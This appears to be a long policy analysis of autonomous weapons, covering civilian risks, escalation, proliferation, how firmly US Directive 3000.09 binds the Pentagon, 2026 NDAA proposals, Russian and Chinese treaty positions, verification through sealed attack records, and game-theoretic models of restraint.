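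Human Rights Watch made the danger to civilians one of its main objections to autonomous weapons in *A Hazard to Human Rights*, a report of April 2025. Edwards summarises its warnings that the weapons could misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable populations and leave nobody accountable when attacks go wrong. The report assesses the weapons under human rights law, which also governs the police, and finds that they would threaten the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and a remedy, as well as human dignity and equal treatment. These are mainly legal arguments and predictions. They are good reasons to demand evidence before anyone uses such weapons against people, but they don't establish how often the weapons would err.

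Finally, opposing machines may react to each other in ways that neither side has tested. The Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says the Russians have begun training the V2U to dodge interceptor drones, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Bondar describes groups of V2Us that scatter when air defences destroy one of them, then regroup. Suppose an interceptor drives such a group away from a trench line and over a village, where the drones resume searching for targets. Each side's software might have worked as intended, but its engineers could not have tested it against the enemy's actual code.

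### Fewer mistakes per strike, more strikes

Even if autonomy does make each strike more accurate, total harm can rise. The expected number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. If an army halves its error rate, the benefit disappears once it carries out twice as many strikes:

| Scenario | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before autonomy | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
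| Half the error rate, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Half the error rate, twice as many strikes | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Half the error rate, ten times as many strikes | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

In the last row, wrongful strikes have increased fivefold. The numbers are invented, but a large increase in volume is realistic. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Autonomy also removes a limit on how many drones an army can use, because soldiers can learn to operate the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS.

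*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, compares the effect of cheaper, more reliable strikes to the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more jobs. Armies may likewise find such strikes worth using against targets they would once have ignored, such as a lone soldier or an ordinary van.

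The pattern could break if an army ran out of targets or used drones in place of more harmful weapons. If one guided drone replaces a barrage of forty shells on the edge of a town, civilians could be safer even though the number of drone strikes goes up. The relevant measure is therefore the total harm from all weapons, including the artillery that drones replace. The American argument rests on the unstated assumption that autonomous weapons will mostly replace cruder ones, while critics assume that armies will mostly add them to the weapons they already use. Ukraine's production figures suggest at least that the number of drone attacks will not stay constant.

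### Escalation and restraint

Heyns worries that autonomous weapons would make it easier for governments to start wars, but remotely piloted drones already raise this concern. Autonomy mostly adds scale, by letting a few people launch attacks that once needed hundreds of pilots. It does benefit soldiers, however, by keeping them out of direct combat. CSIS describes this as an existential necessity for Ukraine, since Russia has far more people to lose.

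On the hopeful view, a government with fewer lives at risk can be more patient. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf region. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a crew had died. But an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American plane flying nearby, so the lack of a crew may have made Iran more willing to fire as well as making the United States more willing to let the matter drop.

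Autonomous weapons could act too fast for people to reconsider. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame they ran for RAND, an American research institute. The players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence, and the result may depend on the players and the scenario, but the mechanism is plausible. If two navies' drones shadow each other and one side's software classifies a sharp turn as an attack, both sides' drones may be firing before anyone ashore has read the first report.

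### Spread to armed groups

Autonomous drones are much easier to copy than fighter jets or cruise missiles. A basic Molniya drone reportedly cost about $300 at first. Bondar found that more than half of the AI-related components investigators recovered from Russian uncrewed systems came from US-based companies, despite heavy sanctions on Russia. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which an armed group could also buy.

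Armed groups already have supply lines for drones. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED findings reported in The Independent. The Emirates denies arming them. The Sudan Tribune reports that a UN inquiry traced supply routes through Chad, southeastern Libya and Somalia's Puntland region.

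Software may be an even smaller obstacle. Many Ukrainian drones let a human override the machine, but The New York Times notes that talented coders anywhere could copy and modify these inexpensive systems, and they could presumably remove the override. Ukrainian companies encrypt their programs to slow down anyone who captures a drone. A group that couldn't break the encryption could start instead from free recognition software, as the V2U's designers apparently did. The weapon would probably be unreliable, but that would matter little to a group that didn't care whom it hit.

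## How firmly does the pledge bind the United States?

American policy can limit these dangers only while the government follows it. The defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which is the Pentagon's own rule, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews it requires. An injured civilian or a foreign government would be unlikely to succeed in enforcing it in court. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes and waivers, but as of December 8, 2026, it had not made the directive's main rules law.

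### Four ways around a review

Suppose a war has begun and the defense secretary wants to send the Army's six-hour drone, which hunts rocket launchers without a radio link, to the front next week. The testers still have doubts about it.

He could have one of the reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary for a waiver, citing urgent military need. The deputy works for him and would probably agree. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must then notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days. The notice must give the Pentagon's reasons, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, adds this duty to title 10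 of the US Code, the permanent body of law on the armed forces. But the law gives Congress no veto over the waiver, and the drone could have been fighting for a month before the notice arrived. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send another notice if the waiver outlasts the estimate, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close this gap.

The secretary could also rewrite the directive so that drones hunting vehicles no longer need senior approval. A fiscal 2024 law would require the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days and explain the change, again after the fact. The president can also order a rewrite, as Donald Trump did in June 2026. The 90-day deadline he set passed on September 3, apparently without a published update.

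A quieter method is to reclassify the drone. Officials might decide that the launchers in one part of the valley are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. It would then need neither a senior review nor a waiver, so the Pentagon would have nothing to notify Congress about. Congress also requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, but a drone classed as semi-autonomous would presumably not appear in them.

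Finally, the Army could skip the review. The officials responsible would be breaking department rules, and the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee might investigate. But the secretary who wanted the drone is also the person who would normally discipline them. If the drone then hit a convoy of refugees, the commander would be accountable under the law of war, with or without the directive.

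### Directive, declaration, statute, treaty

A presidential order outranks a department directive, but the next president can revoke it just as easily. Neither gives outsiders much to enforce. The White House's June memorandum ends with a standard clause under which it creates no enforceable right against the government.

A statute binds the president as well as the Pentagon, and only another act of Congress can repeal it. But presidents sometimes claim that a law intrudes on their powers as commander in chief, and courts are often reluctant to decide such disputes. Congress can still hold hearings and withhold funding. Congress can also weaken a statute by writing a broad waiver into it.

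A treaty adds duties that the United States owes to other governments. Congress can override a treaty inside the United States by passing a later statute, but the country would still be in breach of international law. Leaving a treaty is easier than joining one, because presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties without asking the Senate.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What follows if the United States breaks it |
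|---|---|---|
| Department directive | The defense secretary, or the president by order | Discipline inside the department, questions from Congress |
| Political declaration | The president, without notice | Criticism and a loss of trust |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto | Hearings, loss of funding, perhaps a court order |
| Treaty | In practice the president, usually after a notice period | A breach of international law, for which other parties can demand a remedy |

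The table ranks the instruments by how hard they are to escape, not by how much they forbid. A detailed directive can restrict an army more than a vague treaty does. A specific rule in a statute or treaty would constrain the United States most, and some members of Congress tried to write one in 2026.

### The attempt to write a law

At least five proposals were circulating by early June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had their own proposals, and Senator Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. On June 8 two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the version that got furthest. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee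 accepted most of it into the draft National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The committee also included much of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

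The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but listed what a weapon would need in order to meet it:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end the operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The framework would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban would be much firmer than the promise in the 2022 posture review and would close the possible loophole in the directive for a computer that only times the launch.

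Parts of this draft, read literally, are stricter than anything the Pentagon has promised. Nobody can supervise the Army's drone, or take manual control of it, once it is flying without a radio link. Congress would have to make an exception for such weapons or accept that the Army couldn't use them. Yet the committee did not propose to ban weapons that target people, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A swarm that attacks anyone armed might be allowed if it stayed in contact with a supervisor. The draft also did not mention the directive's waiver, so it was unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it.

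The House preferred to make the Pentagon write the rules. A May draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require it to revise its policies to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditing. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House text allowed a year for this and called for procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The House approach would leave more to the Pentagon but was more ambitious in scope, covering AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force. That would include targeting programs like Maven, which the 2023 directive mostly doesn't cover.

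Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and found the Senate at times more rigid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* instead recommended that the Pentagon first issue its revised directive and Congress then put the directive's main elements into law. That would spare Congress some technical drafting. But if the Pentagon loosened the rules first, Congress would make the looser version permanent.

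The House passed its bill on July 22, and on December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on. The text still needed final votes and the president's signature, so neither chamber's rules were law on that date. The senators who announced the deal did not mention the Senate framework, and how much of it survived, if any, is unconfirmed. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, includes a promise to accelerate autonomous systems and nothing on human judgment, though a single page leaves out most of such a large bill.

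The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does include some provisions on autonomy, including standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for army formations built around drones. Another section concerns the leadership and annual reports of the Pentagon's operational testing office. The subjects of these provisions suggest that Congress is at least as interested in fielding autonomous systems as in restraining them.

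### The dispute with Anthropic

By the time Congress was debating, Anthropic had already tried to limit the Pentagon by contract. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But Hegseth's department had adopted a policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and that the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

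In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settled how much human judgment a weapon requires.

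The Pentagon's refusal to rule out fully autonomous weapons was consistent with the pledge, because Directive 3000.09 has always allowed such weapons if they pass review. The refusal does not show that the Pentagon had put Claude in an autonomous weapon, planned to, or had stopped reviewing such weapons. The government also had a reasonable argument about who should decide, since few people would want a commander to discover in the middle of a battle that a software company objected to the mission.

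The dispute does show that the government would not give an outsider the power to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons. It also shows why it matters that the pledge is policy rather than law. If a supplier has to accept any lawful use, its products can be used in any weapon the law permits, and the Pentagon can change its own policy without changing the law. If Congress or a treaty prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, the same contract would exclude those weapons without Anthropic having to ask.

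The June memorandum went further by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions lasting no more than a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model over safety concerns. The remaining checks are now nearly all inside the government, although suppliers were never a dependable check, since the Pentagon could turn to a competitor with fewer objections.

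### What the Pentagon is building, and what it may cut

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

The project's leaders report directly to him. A November 30 memo sets deadlines for them to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by January 7, and start operations by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command requires legislation, but if Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

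None of this exempts a weapon from the directive. Congress is not necessarily opposed either, since the Senate committee's own draft called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. But the memo describes the new command's mission in terms of speed, scale and low cost, so its commander will have good reason to complain about slow reviews. The three officials who conduct those reviews may also soon have many more designs to consider.

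The Pentagon is speeding up approvals elsewhere too. In October Hegseth ordered faster purchase and fielding of weapons that shoot down drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth reissued the guidance with corrections in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The order is weak evidence that the pledge is eroding, because weapons that shoot at drones are among the easiest to justify and the directive already exempts many of them from senior review. Hegseth's January AI strategy is stronger evidence because it covers the whole department. It contains the line "speed wins" and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly.

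The Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Senate framework would have relied on it to establish that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. With that cut and twice as many weapons to test, the office would have a sixth as much money for each one. Total testing money per weapon would fall by less, because the armed services do much of their own testing. But the services have a stake in the weapons they want, so their tests are a poor substitute for independent ones.

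The cut was only a request, and Congress decides the budget. The June memorandum also calls for an AI test range and standard methods of testing AI in national security. These could make up some of the loss if the Pentagon funds them.

Congress has also asked for more oversight, but slowly and with little money. The fiscal 2026 act required a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including ways to keep appropriate human decision-making. The committee has no budget or staff of its own, and by the end of June, three months after the legal deadline, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. A second team must write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and apply it by January 2028 to the major ones, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. A targeting model that only a few drone crews use could fall below that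 threshold, however many people its recommendations affect.

### Why the policy might hold anyway

The directive has lasted longer than many laws. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first Trump administration could have scrapped it but didn't. When the Biden administration revised it in 2023, the Pentagon announced that its core "remains unchanged" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The second Trump administration has been quick to cancel its predecessor's AI policies, but it ordered an update to the directive rather than a repeal.

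That record is some evidence that the pledge is firm, but for most of those years the policy barely constrained the armed forces. As of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through senior review, and armed forces seldom fight to abolish a rule that has never stopped them from doing anything. The policy will probably come under more pressure in the years ahead, when the Pentagon wants autonomous drones in large numbers. The new yearly reviews could keep the directive up to date, but they also give anyone who finds a requirement inconvenient a regular chance to remove it.

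A better reason for confidence is that commanders don't want weapons that behave unpredictably. The Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003, and no officer wants to explain why a drone attacked its own unit. Military lawyers want to be able to defend a strike afterwards. When Gallego warned Hegseth in June about friendly fire and lost bases, he also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory. These practical military concerns would survive a change of administration.

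An army's interest in reliable weapons protects some people better than others. It has strong reasons to avoid killing its own soldiers and allies, and weaker ones to avoid killing civilians in a country it is fighting. The pledge also promises more than reliability. A swarm that reliably attacked everyone in a trench might satisfy its commander while leaving little room for human judgment about any of them.

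Defenders of the policy can also fairly point out that treaties don't last forever. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did. In 2025 Lithuania withdrew from the ban on cluster munitions, and Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland moved to leave the ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. A government that feels threatened enough will probably leave a treaty if it can.

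But the United States would have to leave a treaty openly and wait for its withdrawal to take effect, which would give other governments time to object or prepare. The CCW's rule on leaving in wartime could make the wait much longer. By contrast, the deputy defense secretary could sign a waiver for the Army's drone on the first morning of a war, and the drone could be flying that afternoon.

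## Would rivals obey a treaty, and could anyone check?

The strategic objection to a treaty is that it might stop only the United States from launching that drone. Russia and China could refuse to join, or join and cheat. American drones would then have to wait for a human decision, or break off their attacks when the enemy jammed their radios, while the enemy's drones kept attacking.

A country that gave up autonomous weapons could be at a real disadvantage against rivals that kept them. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that these weapons can work without a constant radio link, may make up for a shortage of soldiers, and are expendable if they are cheap. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers speed the strongest military motive for having them, although he supports a ban. A machine can react in a fraction of a second,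 while the radio link delays a remote pilot by seconds and thinking perhaps adds minutes. The delay hardly matters against a weak enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or the drone.

The United States would probably also find cheating harder than its rivals would. An American programme to put banned software into thousands of drones would involve contractors, congressional staff and officers, any of whom might talk to a reporter. Russian and Chinese officials have less to fear from their press and legislatures.

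Inspectors might catch a country that cheats, but they can do nothing about one that never joined.

### What Russia and China have said

Russia openly opposes an immediate ban. Interfax's *Россия не поддерживает немедленный запрет на автономное оружие* (2026) quotes Oleg Postnikov, the foreign ministry's arms control director, who said on October 19 that Russia does not support the "radically minded" states seeking one. He said existing law already applies in full, so he saw no convincing grounds for further restrictions. He also wanted governments to agree on terms, including a definition of "artificial intelligence", before they discussed new rules. Agreeing on terms could take years and would add little, since the main definitions of autonomous weapons don't depend on AI.

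On November 16 another official from his department called new limits premature, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026). Russia's opposition then weakened the outcome of the review conference, Arab News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Russia and the United States make almost the same legal argument. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) lists both, along with Israel, among the military powers that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. Postnikov also pointed out that Washington "categorically rejects" any limits on using these weapons. Each government can therefore cite the other's refusal to justify its own.

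China's position is harder to pin down. At the CCW's 2016 review conference it supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*. By April 2018, as Lawfare noted, a new Chinese paper had dropped that support and defined the weapons very narrowly, though the Chinese delegation called for a ban a few days later. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) returned to the laser protocol as a model, but only for weapons with all five of these characteristics:

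1. the weapon is lethal;
2. no human intervenes in or controls any part of its task;
3. nobody can stop it once it has started;
4. it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
5. it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any army would want a weapon that China's proposed ban covers, and the law of war already forbids one that attacks regardless of the target. The Army's hypothetical six-hour drone is lethal, operates without human control and cannot be called off, but the ban would not cover it because it hunts only rocket launchers and does not learn in flight. A swarm that attacks anyone armed could escape the ban if its engineers added a recall signal.

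China would regulate other autonomous weapons under a surprisingly strict condition: humans must be able to suspend them "at any time". The six-hour drone would fail that test too, so it is neither clearly banned nor clearly acceptable. But China would let each country choose its own measures, so countries could easily weaken the condition. In the paper, China also asks the experts to distinguish weapons that target people from those that target equipment. The Red Cross proposal makes the same distinction, but China does not offer to ban either category outright.

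The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains that China still supports a binding treaty in principle, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after agreement on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN committee voted for a resolution on completing the elements of an instrument. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The same month, China (2025) told the CCW parties that it wanted to balance "legitimate military security needs" with humanitarian concerns, and did not call for treaty negotiations. China and the United States declined to sign even a non-binding commitment at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

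If the United States joined a treaty on the Red Cross model now, Russia would almost certainly stay out. China might join a treaty that banned very little.

### Two drones that differ only in software

If China did join, inspectors visiting one of its bases might find two drones with identical hardware, one that waits for a pilot to choose the target and one that can find and attack people by itself. The inspectors could tell them apart only by reading their software, which few armies would allow. Even if they found nothing wrong, the army could upload a different version after they left. Altmann concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, judged limits on AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it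 recommended looking for ways to check them.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that switching a weapon to full autonomy might be as easy as "throwing a (software) switch", but they expected that an army would need a lot of testing before it could rely on the weapon. This gives some hope of detecting violations, because large tests are hard to hide from satellites, defectors and foreign spies.

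That reasoning works best for a treaty that bans all autonomous attack. Under a two-tier treaty, an army could openly test drones that hunt tanks, and satellite images would not show whether some of those drones were also programmed to target people.

### Sealing the record of an attack

Because nobody can reliably check the drone beforehand, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking the attack afterwards:

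1. When an operator orders a strike, the control station records what was on the screen, where the operator's hands were, which commands went out, and who was responsible. The army keeps this record.
2. A computer converts the record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order. It also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fired.
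4. A treaty organisation collects the hashes during regular inspections. They would be gibberish to an enemy who stole them.
5. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record.

The organisation could check a random sample of attacks. If 1% of an army's attacks had no real human order, and the records showed this, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the share were only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 26%.

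The method would be good at showing that someone had changed a record or invented one later. It would also expose an officer who approved a target every two seconds, because the record includes what he saw and when he pressed the button. So it would be useful even without a treaty, for instance to the Pentagon's own investigators.

But a matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged. An army could have a soldier press a button for the camera while software chose the targets, or it could use secret drones with no glass boxes. Altmann would have drones that destroy themselves transmit their data just before impact, but jamming could prevent this. If a drone lost its link while chasing a truck and then attacked a pedestrian, the last record at the control station would show only the truck. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study possible ways of cheating.

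Another problem is that Gubrud and Altmann designed the method for a treaty that requires a human to choose each target, with exceptions such as missile defence. The Red Cross's proposed treaty would let machines choose tanks as targets, so a strike without a human order could be legal. To show that it was, the army would also have to seal the drone's camera images and stored target profiles. Altmann also suggests looking for drones that react too quickly for human control, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could direct. These signs would indicate autonomy, but they wouldn't show whether the drones were targeting people.

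### Wreckage and visible limits

Investigators can also examine the site of a suspicious attack. The wreckage usually lands on the victim's territory, so they don't need the attacker's permission. The missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia were evidence of this kind. If a memory chip survived the explosion and the maker hadn't encrypted it, it might reveal more, including whether the software contained a profile of a person. A drone with a working antenna would be harder to judge, because its pilot may not have been using it. Since the victim has a motive to exaggerate, a neutral laboratory would have to confirm the findings.

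Treaties can avoid the software problem by limiting things inspectors can see. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have been the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounts under the wings. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Negotiators could instead limit the size of these vehicles or the number each army owns, much as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks and combat aircraft.

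Numerical limits could work for uncrewed jets and warships, which are expensive and hard to hide, but not for a $300 drone that a workshop can assemble from commercial parts. Limits also would not show how a permitted drone chose its targets, although they would restrict the damage a cheating army could do.

### What happened to earlier treaties

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) presents earlier treaties as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Those treaties are good models for the legal wording, but they also provide evidence about whether countries obey such agreements.

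| Treaty | Military value given up | Means of checking | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Small | None | Iran and North Korea, but no major power |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate: mines are a cheap way to slow infantry | Annual reports, possible fact-finding missions, private monitors | The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and others |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Larger: one shell can hit troops across a wide area | Similar to the mine treaty | The United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, Israel and others |
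| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate: deadly to unprepared troops, less so to troops with masks | Declarations, regular inspections and a permanent organisation | Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan; Israel signed but has not ratified |

The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections, and no army is known to have made such lasers a regular weapon. This shows that a weapons ban can work without verification. But armies gave up very little, since they could still use lasers to guide bombs and measure distances.

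The mine treaty achieved more against greater resistance. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The stigma also affected the United States, where President Obama restricted the use of these mines outside Korea in 2014 without joining the treaty. Then Russia, which had never joined, laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In March 2026, Le Poidevin noted that European countries had withdrawn over Russian threats. All five that had moved to leave were out by then. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during a war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations.

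These withdrawals are the best historical evidence for the strategic objection. Countries that had obeyed the treaty for years decided it was too risky to keep obeying it while a dangerous neighbour did not. But they left openly instead of cheating, and about 160 countries remained.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty have also obeyed it, as far as anyone knows, though in 2025 Lithuania became the first to withdraw. Countries outside the treaty, including Russia and Syria, have used these weapons heavily, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. The stigma did affect some American business. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

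The chemical weapons treaty has by far the strongest inspections, and no country has left it. The United States and Russia destroyed the huge stockpiles they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and then used chlorine and sarin, according to the treaty's investigators, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. American opponents had predicted cheating before the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. They were right, but the cheating hasn't given any army a decisive advantage over the United States, which can respond to gas with masks and conventional weapons.

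A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would most resemble the mine treaty. Both kinds of weapon attack whoever sets off a sensor, both can be cheap, and the same three powers are likely to stay out. But soldiers can count mines and blow them up, while a banned drone might differ from a legal anti-tank drone by only one computer file. Drones can also pursue people instead of waiting for them, so governments would probably find them harder to give up than mines.

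The precedent for a wider ban, one that included weapons against tanks and radars, is worse. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. The rule made submarines much less useful, and navies abandoned it in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

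### When does restraint pay?

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, Newswav reports. In this game theory problem, two sides that each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the table below, the United States and a rival each choose whether to build a banned weapon. The numbers are invented. The American payoff comes first, and higher is better.

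| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the United States gets 5 points by building autonomous weapons and only 3 by holding back too. If the rival builds them, the United States gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. It should therefore build in either case, and so should the rival. Both end up with 1, although both could have had 3. A treaty doesn't help if either side can break it secretly and without penalty.

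The result depends on three assumptions: that the weapon gives a large advantage, that nobody catches cheats, and that building the weapon is safe.

**The weapon may give little advantage, as with blinding lasers.** A side that builds it alone might get 2.5, because the cost and the bad reputation outweigh the small gain, while the other side still gets 2. If both build, each gets 1.5. Each side then does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

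**Inspectors may catch cheats.** Let *p* be the chance that they do, and assume that the other side then builds the weapon too, which leaves both sides with 1 point. The cheat can expect 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. If *p* is more than one half, this is less than the 3 points it would get by obeying. Sanctions that took a further 4 points from a cheat that was caught would lower this threshold to one quarter.

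Countries still need to trust each other even when inspectors can detect cheating. If inspectors catch 75% of cheats, a country does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is obeying or building. Blanchard and Goussac name eroded trust as one reason the talks have moved slowly. The sealed records also might not reach inspectors for a year, and the cheat could have won the war by then.

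**Each side may fear accidents.** The weapon might attack its own troops or start a fight that nobody ordered. If the expected harm from accidents is 3 points for any side that builds, each side does better by not building, whatever the other does. If the expected harm is only 1.5 points, each side would avoid building if the other built, but would still like to be the only one with the weapon.

| Assumption | US payoff if rival restrains itself: hold back / build | US payoff if rival builds: hold back / build | Best American choice |
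|---|---|---|---|
| Original dilemma | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Build |
| Little advantage | 3 / 2.5 | 2 / 1.5 | Hold back |
| Inspectors catch 75% of cheats | 3 / 2 | 0.75 / 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Accidents cost any builder 3 | 3 / 2 | 0 / −2 | Hold back |

The 0 for a country that holds back alone may also be too pessimistic. Interceptor drones, jammers and strikes on the launch site would probably counter a swarm that hunts soldiers better than another such swarm would. The Red Cross proposal would still allow all of these, along with autonomous weapons that attack enemy vehicles. If these options raised the American payoff for holding back alone above 1, the United States would do better to hold back even if Russia built the banned weapons.

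The strategic objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against a ban on those that target people. A navy that could not automatically shoot down missiles might lose its ships. It is less clear how much an army would lose if its drones could attack trucks, artillery and radars on their own but needed a person to choose each human target. In Ukraine, where jamming is severe and infantry often move on foot, the loss could be serious. Nobody appears to have published a good estimate.

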